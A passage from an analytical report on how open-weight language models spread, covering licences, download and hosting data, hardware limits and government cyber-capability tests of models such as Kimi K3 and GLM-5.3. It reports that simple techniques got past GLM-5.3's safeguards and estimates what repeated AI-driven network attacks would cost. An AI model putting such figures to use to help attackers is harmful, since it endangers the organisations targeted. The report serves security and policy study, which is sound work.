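because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program corrects the weights. Moonshot trained K2, with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴, below the line. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross it after 16 trillion tokens, almost the same amount of text. Moonshot would therefore probably gain nothing under this exemption by giving K3 a permissive licence.

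The exemption therefore gives makers of smaller models, which most people can already run, a reason to drop commercial restrictions. Özcan and colleagues would instead tie openness to demonstrated safety, using a tiered system in which developers assess a model's risks before deciding how widely to release it.

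## What do adoption data from past releases show?

The licence and hardware explanations lead to different predictions about which open-weight models people use. Nobody records who runs a downloaded model, so researchers have to test these predictions with indirect, incomplete measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face | Copies from other sites, copying inside a company, whether anyone ran the model |
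| Hosted tokens | Text that passes through a marketplace such as OpenRouter | Developers' own services, direct contracts with hosts, private machines |
| Research papers | Models that scientists say they used | Everyone who doesn't publish |
| Internet scans | Private model servers that anyone can reach | Servers behind a password or firewall |

### Two records of downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the best-known open language models, recording each model's total Hugging Face downloads daily to measure growth. By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, counting every request for a model's files, including those from automated software.

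Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads. Unlike Lambert and Brand, they included image generators and the many small models that classify text or pictures. Their main figures exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. They hired people to label details such as licences by hand for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

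### Most people download small models

The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A few very large models are enough to produce this gap between the mean and the median. If 97% of downloads went to a model with 400 million parameters and 3% to one with 671 billion, the median would be 400 million and the mean 20.5 billion. DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with 671 billion parameters each, made up 3.8% of the downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, so they may account for most of the rise in the mean.

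Longpre and colleagues conclude that most people's computing power has grown modestly while a minority has moved to very large models. They find that the average newly published model is larger than the average downloaded one, and suggest that users may take more than a year to catch up.

Among language models alone, those under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. The table summarises their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class on 23 May 2026. The memory column uses the usual calculation for 4-bit weights.

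| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Median downloads of the top ten | Most downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Under 0.5 GB | 19.2 million | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) |
| 1–5 billion | 0.5–2.5 GB | 60.5 million | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) |
| 7–9 billion | 3.5–4.5 GB | 50.5 million | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) |
| 10–50 billion | 5–25 GB | 21.7 million | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) |
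| 50–100 billion | 25–50 GB | 6.2 million | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) |
| 100–250 billion | 50–125 GB | 4.6 million | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) |
| Over 250 billion | Over 125 GB | 10.3 million | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) |

Median downloads fall eightfold between the 7–9 billion parameter class and the 50–100 billion class, which is roughly where models stop fitting on a gaming card. The decline doesn't continue at larger sizes, and the largest models have about twice the downloads of those in the 100–250 billion class, although they need far more memory. People who already have to rent accelerators or buy a server probably choose the strongest model available instead of the smallest. Hardware limits therefore fit the data well for people with one ordinary machine but poorly for companies.

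Hugging Face (2026) made a similar comparison of top-ten medians in March and found only a fourfold gap between models of 1–9 billion parameters and those above 100 billion. It also warned that automated testing inflates the counts for small models.

The counts for large models probably overstate how many full copies were downloaded. DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits per weight, so a full copy takes up about 670 GB, and 24.8 million copies would come to more than 16 million terabytes. That is hard to believe for one model, so many of the requests probably fetched only a small configuration file or part of the weights.

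The overall pattern was the same in the summer of 2026. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those over 100 billion had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report. These totals somewhat overstate the dominance of small models because they include the old, automatically fetched models that Longpre and colleagues filter out. No comparable figures are public for Kimi K3. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that K3's popularity on Hugging Face rose quickly in its first month, but the ranking it describes is based on likes, and people can like a model they cannot run.

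### The Relative Adoption Metric

Raw downloads make almost every large model look unpopular. Lambert and Brand therefore compare a model with others of similar size at the same age:

Relative Adoption Metric = D ÷ C

where D is the model's downloads a given number of days after release, and C is the downloads that the tenth most downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is on course for the top ten in its class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had 429,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth model in its class had about 22,400 at that age, so the score is 19.2.

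Dividing by the tenth model's figure keeps one or two extremely popular models from distorting the comparison. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) describes an earlier version that divided by the median of the top ten. The median is higher, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | Downloads by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 10.3 million |
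| GLM-5 | 5.9 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 8.1 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 10.4 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 million |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 685,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 648,000 |

Either its licence or its size could explain the success of gpt-oss-120b, which has an Apache licence and fits on a single 80 GB accelerator. Licence and size explain the other rows less well. Z.ai released both GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 under the MIT licence, yet GLM-5, the larger model, had a score about 30 times as high after 30 days. Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5 each have about a trillion parameters and similar licence terms, but K2.5 had more than nine times as many downloads by day 90. Differences in quality, timing and publicity evidently matter a great deal among models that few people can run at home.

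DeepSeek V3.2 shows that early scores can be a poor guide to later adoption. Its score stayed below 1 for its first 90 days, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. By 23 May, less than 180 days after release, it had 16 million downloads and was fourth in its class. About 96% of those downloads came after day 90. Lambert and Brand don't explain the jump, which could reflect new users or one company's servers fetching the files repeatedly. Such a late rise is unusual, because interest in an open model normally peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

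Another weakness of the metric is that its top size class has no upper limit, so a score for K3 would compare it with models such as GLM-4.7, which has 358 billion parameters and needs about an eighth as much memory.

### Similar sizes, different licences

DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B seem to offer a natural test of how licences affect adoption. R1 has the MIT licence. Llama's licence bans some uses and includes a threshold clause, and users have to fill in a form before downloading the model. By 23 May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads and Llama had 20.6 million. R1 was released six months later, so it averaged about 1.6 million downloads a month, compared with 0.9 million for Llama.

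But the two models differ in other ways:

- R1 works through a problem before answering, and its release in January 2025 attracted enormous publicity.
- Llama 3.1 405B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it reads all its weights for every token. At 4 bits, a workstation with 800 GB a second of memory bandwidth could produce at most 4 tokens a second with Llama and 43 with R1.
- Llama needs less memory, about 203 GB at 4 bits against R1's 336 GB.

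The download counts are also doubtful. The 20.6 million downloads are for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions. The instruction-following version, which most people would want, has only 3.9 million. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, the instruction-following one has more downloads, so automated requests may account for much of the larger model's total. The pair therefore shows that a restrictive licence didn't prevent heavy downloading, but not how many downloads Meta lost because of the licence.

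Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family is a better test because all seven sizes came out in September 2024, but two had stricter licences. The download figures, again for 23 May 2026, come from Lambert and Brand's lists and cover the instruction-following versions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 42.9 million |
| 1.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 175 million |
| 3 billion | Non-commercial | 89.4 million |
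| 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million |
| 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | 37.6 million |
| 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | 22.2 million |
| 72 billion | Threshold clause | 6.7 million |

The 3-billion-parameter model, which has a non-commercial licence, has 42% fewer downloads than the average of the 1.5- and 7-billion models. The licence may be the cause, although companies and software makers could also have settled on those two sizes for other reasons. The licence can't have deterred many individuals, because the model still has twice the downloads of the similar-sized Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Size seems to matter more, since downloads fall sixfold between 7 and 32 billion parameters with no change of licence.

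The 72-billion-parameter model fell even further, but its threshold clause is unlikely to be the cause, since it affects only products with more than 100 million monthly users. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has stricter terms and more than three times as many downloads.

More recent releases also show no clear advantage for permissive licences. The *Artifacts Hub* from Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lists five large models released within ten days of each other in August and September 2026.

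| Model | Parameters | Licence | Score after 7 days | OpenRouter tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | MIT | 4.94 | 1.8 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Alibaba's own | 4.09 | Not listed |
| GLM-5.3 | Not listed | Z.ai's own | 3.39 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 304 billion | MIT | 2.81 | Not listed |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | 770 billion | Apache 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.9 trillion |

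The two models with custom licences rank between the two MIT-licensed ones, and the Apache-licensed model comes last by a wide margin. Five models are too few to measure the effect of licence terms, but a strong preference for permissive terms should have been visible here.

### Downloads by type of licence

Longpre and colleagues also measured how downloads divide between licences. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the full figures for the hand-labelled models.

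| Licence | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open use, such as MIT and Apache | 81.4% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| None stated | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Attribution required | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Among models that state a licence, the share with open-use licences fell from 98% to 77% in 2023, then rose to 81% in 2024 and was 80% in 2025. The paper's text describes a steep decline, but the table supports this only for the period before 2023. The early fall coincided with the arrival of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence bans listed uses. Over the same period, image generators rose from 0.3% to 27.9% of downloads.

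The paper also attributes the decline mainly to acceptable use policies. Their share grew by 9.7 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but the share for models with no stated licence grew by 13.9. Nearly a third of downloads go to models that state no terms on their page, so the licence probably doesn't decide whether those users use the model.

These shares reflect what developers publish as well as what users prefer. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. A user who chose among those models without reading the licence terms would usually get a fairly permissive licence.

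### Repackaged and compressed copies

Many people download a model from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues find that three organisations that convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any model developer. It prepares files for LM Studio, a program for running language models on personal computers. Comfy, which mostly handles image and video models, had 5.4%. Mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's machines and published the 181 GB version of K3, had 2.6%.

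Quantized models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. These figures cover only the hand-labelled models, so they aren't directly comparable with the repackagers' share, but both suggest that a growing number of people need a smaller file than the developer's. The rising share of quantized models is some of the best evidence that hardware limits what people run, because a user with enough memory has little reason to accept a compressed copy.

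Official download counts understate home use. When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from lmstudio-community, the download isn't included in the count on Alibaba's own page. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues correct for this by tracing each copy back to the original model. Lambert and Brand track the main releases and leave repackaged files out of their count of modified models, because these would inflate the totals for small, popular models.

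### Use through hosts

A host needs to download a model only once to serve it to thousands of customers, so hosted use can grow with little effect on download figures. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. Lambert and Brand report that by January 2026 its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had risen from zero to 27.2%, with no matching rise in downloads. In May it was not among the ten most downloaded models of its class.

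Downloads understate the use of Tencent's Hy4 preview even more. It handled 1.9 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in September, slightly more than GLM-5.3-Flash. But it had only 6,400 downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 761,000 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

A developer can also rank high in total downloads after its share of hosted use has fallen. Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none was in the monthly top ten. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand no data below the top ten, so Meta's remaining share is unknown. Meta still ranked second to Alibaba in total downloads in March 2026.

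Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it has a limited range of models and users and favours models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand find that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Both can be right, because downloads and tokens agree on broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models, but can differ more than a hundredfold for a single model.

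OpenRouter has grown so quickly that older figures are a poor guide to current use. It processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Open-weight models' share rose from 31% to 78%, so their weekly volume grew more than a hundredfold, from about 1.7 to 195 trillion tokens. The number of hosts grew from 78 to 131. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open-weight models. By 22 November, DeepSeek's models had held the top two places for five weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

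Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Agents resend earlier text at every step, so their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a human's. In November, accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. A few companies that use agents heavily can therefore push a model to the top of the ranking.

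This growth was mainly in models that few individuals could run themselves, which supports the hardware explanation's claim that large models become heavily used when hosts supply the accelerators. Licences may also have had an effect, but OpenRouter data can't show which hosts avoided a model because of its terms.

### What researchers and ordinary operators run

Scientific papers provide evidence of adoption that doesn't depend on download or token counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers used in papers from 2026. Among papers that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers and gpt-oss in only 0.7%, although gpt-oss-120b had six times as many downloads as any other model of its size. Publication delays explain part of this difference, since research takes months to publish and OpenAI released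 gpt-oss only in August 2025. The rest suggests that many gpt-oss downloads come from companies or automated systems rather than scientists.

Internet scans come closest to showing what ordinary operators run on their own machines. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, answers requests from anywhere and lists its installed models if its owner leaves it open to the internet. In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Most ran the same few model families, chiefly Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, in the same compressed formats. Nearly half could call tools. In the download data, the most popular Llama and Qwen2 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and would fit on an ordinary gaming card.

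Anyone who finds an open server can use it at the owner's expense, so these servers accidentally provide a small amount of free hosting. They don't provide access to a model like K3, which ordinary operators can't load. A company that runs K3 on rented accelerators would normally keep its server behind a firewall, where scans can't detect it, and would count as at most one download in the figures.

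## How fast does a frontier capability reach ordinary hardware?

A frontier capability, something only the best models can do, reaches different people at different times. Anyone with a Moonshot account could use Kimi K3 on launch day, and customers of outside hosts could use it eleven days later, but K3 may never run well on a gaming PC. Home users have to wait for a much smaller model that can do the same things. Three intervals are therefore worth measuring separately: the days from a model's launch to its first hosted and compressed copies, the number of months open-weight models trail closed ones, and the time until a model that fits on one gaming card matches an older frontier model.

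### K3's first two weeks

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own apps and paid service, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It wrote in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, that it was already working with hosts and open-source maintainers to prepare other systems for the model. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that the company met its deadline.

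| Date | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own service | Anyone with a Moonshot account |
| About 20 July | Moonshot stops taking new subscriptions | Nobody |
| 23 July | British and American government testers publish a cyber assessment | Nobody |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights, and seven outside hosts already sell K3 on OpenRouter | Customers of those hosts, and anyone with eight B300s |
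| 28 July | Hyperstack has K3 running on 32 H100s | People who rent older accelerators |
| Within days | The first quantized and pruned copies appear | Owners of smaller servers and very large workstations |

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot paused subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Outside hosts could serve some of that demand once they had the weights, so the release made both hosted access and private use easier.

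For someone who wanted K3's help with hacking, 16 July mattered more than 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. The government testers used K3 before the weights were out, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A misuser with an account could have asked for the same help. From 27 July, Moonshot could no longer cut that person off.

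### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs similarly and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

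One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software operates without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

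The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. In the main one, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
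|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the 4-to-7-month range because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro and was already behind the frontier for hacking. The headline figure describes the best open model available, which is reasonable because a misuser can choose that model.

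At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI didn't run the open models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. K3 would probably cost a little over $42 per run, since customers of one host paid an average of $0.42 per million input tokens and output costs extra.

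These results have several limits:

- The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the shorter lags.
- When a model stalls, the results don't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.
- AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
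- The tests cover hacking only. The lag in biology could be quite different.

AISI also tested models that someone could already run, so its lag covers only the time until a capable open model exists. People without the hardware or a host willing to run the model wait longer.

### K3 against the American frontier

A week after K3's launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each score reflects how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

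| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full control | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

K3 was the best open-weight model tested, but it was far behind the American models. It completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. But an attacker can retry. If each run has a 10% chance of success, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success, for roughly $1,000 in tokens. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single success in ten runs, and a real company might notice some of the failures.

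The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets versions with safeguards on, so K3 may have been more useful to an ordinary attacker than a stronger closed model that refused to help. The assessment does not state the lag in months, and its overall estimate for K3 is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which Moonshot denies, could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn from few examples of advanced hacking. Whatever the cause, a lasting weakness at hacking is unlikely given Moonshot's next major release.

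### Is the gap still narrowing?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both versions use the same base model, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 therefore probably needs about the same memory as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had not gained full control in any ExploitBench task, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. That paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anyone with a machine that ran GLM-5.2 could get the new capability by downloading the new weights.

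Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model Anthropic released in June, using three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

Most of the other estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Open-weight models* page lists findings on different abilities, including one test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compares GLM-5.3's hacking ability with that of earlier closed frontier models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

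| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
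| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months to K3.1 Pro's launch, 5 to its weights |

The gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and there's no sign that it has narrowed since. The general gap has been three to four months throughout, though Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider in spring 2026 than in October 2025.

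*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports larger gaps and a different trend. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. Developers can train for public tests, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, many published estimates understate the lag.

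The counting method also affects the measured lag. This analysis records a separate lag for each old score that an open model passes, even when it passes several at once. One result for Kimi K2.5 therefore shows a lag of ten months, although the model itself was closer to the frontier than that, according to a comment on the analysis.

An average lag can also hide sudden changes. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. The lag can grow by months when a model like that appears, then shrink when an open model reaches the same level.

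### When does an old frontier model fit on a gaming card?

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It began by working out how large a model each card could hold:

largest model = (card memory − conversation record − software) ÷ bytes per weight

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. Epoch sets aside about 7.1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for software, and assumes each weight takes 0.54 bytes, the typical size after 4-bit compression. That leaves room for about 42 billion weights, which Epoch rounds to 40 billion. For the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, the limit is 28 billion.

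Epoch then fitted a trend line to the scores of the best open models below these limits, and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
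| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's preferences between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index includes the other two, so they aren't independent confirmation of a seven-month lag. Epoch also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer.

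In its data, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion weights, scored 33% in April 2024, apparently matching it. But users on LM Arena still rated GPT-4 clearly higher, at 1,275 points to 1,201. Google's Gemma 2 27B beat GPT-4 on both measures in June 2024, so the lag was ten months on GPQA-Diamond and a year on LM Arena.

The estimate fits short questions better than agent tasks. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. At that length the conversation record takes up about 16 GB, which reduces the largest model an RTX 5090 can run to around 25 billion weights. The coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed on K3 typically used nearly 18 times Epoch's allowance. Home users who want an agent to carry out a long task will probably wait longer than a year, unless they keep part of the model in slower memory. Epoch excluded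 that option because it slows the model so much, and thinks including it would shorten the lag only modestly.

Epoch's list of research on open models shows no newer version of this estimate. The closest 2026 equivalent is in *The Desktop Frontier*, where Ahmad Osman (2026), a specialist in running models at home, expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on AISI's narrow tasks, so the total lag between closed models and home hardware would be almost two years. This is one speaker's forecast, but it gives a reason to doubt that every capability reaches home hardware within a year.

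### The falling price of old capabilities

People who pay a host benefit from the same trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, combines data on the cost of running different models on benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, a job that costs $42 today would cost $4 to $8 in a year and at most $1.70 after two.

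Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports a similar trend in the price per token, which fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for models of equal performance, though the drop varied widely by task. The two measures can diverge because a model that reasons at length may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the fall to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. Cheaper chips can't explain much of the recent fall, since H100-class accelerators have not become cheaper to rent. Smaller and better-trained models probably matter more. The newest capabilities, however, have become more expensive, and K3 costs several times as much as K2.

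### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which let developers do more with the same money each year. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies already ahead, can train a better model than before. Developers with the most computing power therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

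Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a large laboratory has 600 units of computing and a small one has 100, and neither budget changes. The table shows what each budget is equivalent to in this year's units.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 600 |
| Next year | 600 | 3,600 |
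| The year after | 3,600 | 21,600 |

The small laboratory reaches the large one's current level after a year, but by then the large one is six times further on. If both have the same methods, the lag is:

lag in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months behind. The measured lag of 4 to 7 months would fit a laboratory with roughly a third to a half of the leader's computing power. Open-weight developers with less than that must be catching up in other ways, and Epoch AI lists distillation among the reasons for the short lag. The formula also assumes that new methods spread immediately, but they don't when closed laboratories keep them secret.

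The same two effects explain what happens on home machines. A gaming card's memory grew by a third between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, but the models that fit on it improved quickly. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, about 67 times as many as the Gemma model that overtook it a year later. The largest models used similar improvements and also grew about fourfold in size between R1 and K3. A home user can therefore fall further behind in the size of model they can run while gaining abilities that needed a data centre a year or two earlier.

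A model's danger depends on its absolute capabilities as well as its rank among other models. A model that can break into an unprotected company network can still do so after better models appear. It becomes less dangerous only if defenders use the better models to fix the weaknesses it exploits.

### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time available for that work, between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. AISI uses "preparation time" for the months when defenders have the best closed models and attackers don't yet have an equivalent without safeguards.

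The buffer is longer for some users than for others. The table gives estimates for hacking ability at the level of Claude Mythos 5, counted from Anthropic's release of the model in June 2026.

| Who might misuse the capability | When they get it | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of Moonshot | October 2026, with K3.1 Pro's launch | About 4 months |
| Customer of an outside host, or someone renting accelerators | November 2026, with its weights | About 5 months |
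| Owner of one gaming card | December 2026 to June 2027 by Epoch's estimate; 2028 or later if Osman is right | 6 months to well over a year |

Expensive hardware might therefore give defenders an extra month to more than a year against people who run models at home, but no extra time against people who use a host, since outside hosts were selling access to K3 on the day its weights came out.

In April, Anthropic tried to use the buffer by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

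After a flaw is found, developers have to write a fix and users have to install it, and the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

Defenders outside programmes like Glasswing may also have to wait for open weights. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack in July. For a small organisation without access to the best closed models, this delay helps mainly if someone else finds the flaws in its software and it installs the updates in time.

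## Which kinds of misuse does expensive hardware hold back?

Expensive hardware holds back some harmful uses of a model far more than others, because different uses need very different amounts of inference. Advice on making a weapon might take a few long answers. A spam, fraud or propaganda campaign needs many short texts, which don't have to be especially good. An agent that breaks into a company's network works on its own for hours and can use tens of millions of tokens.

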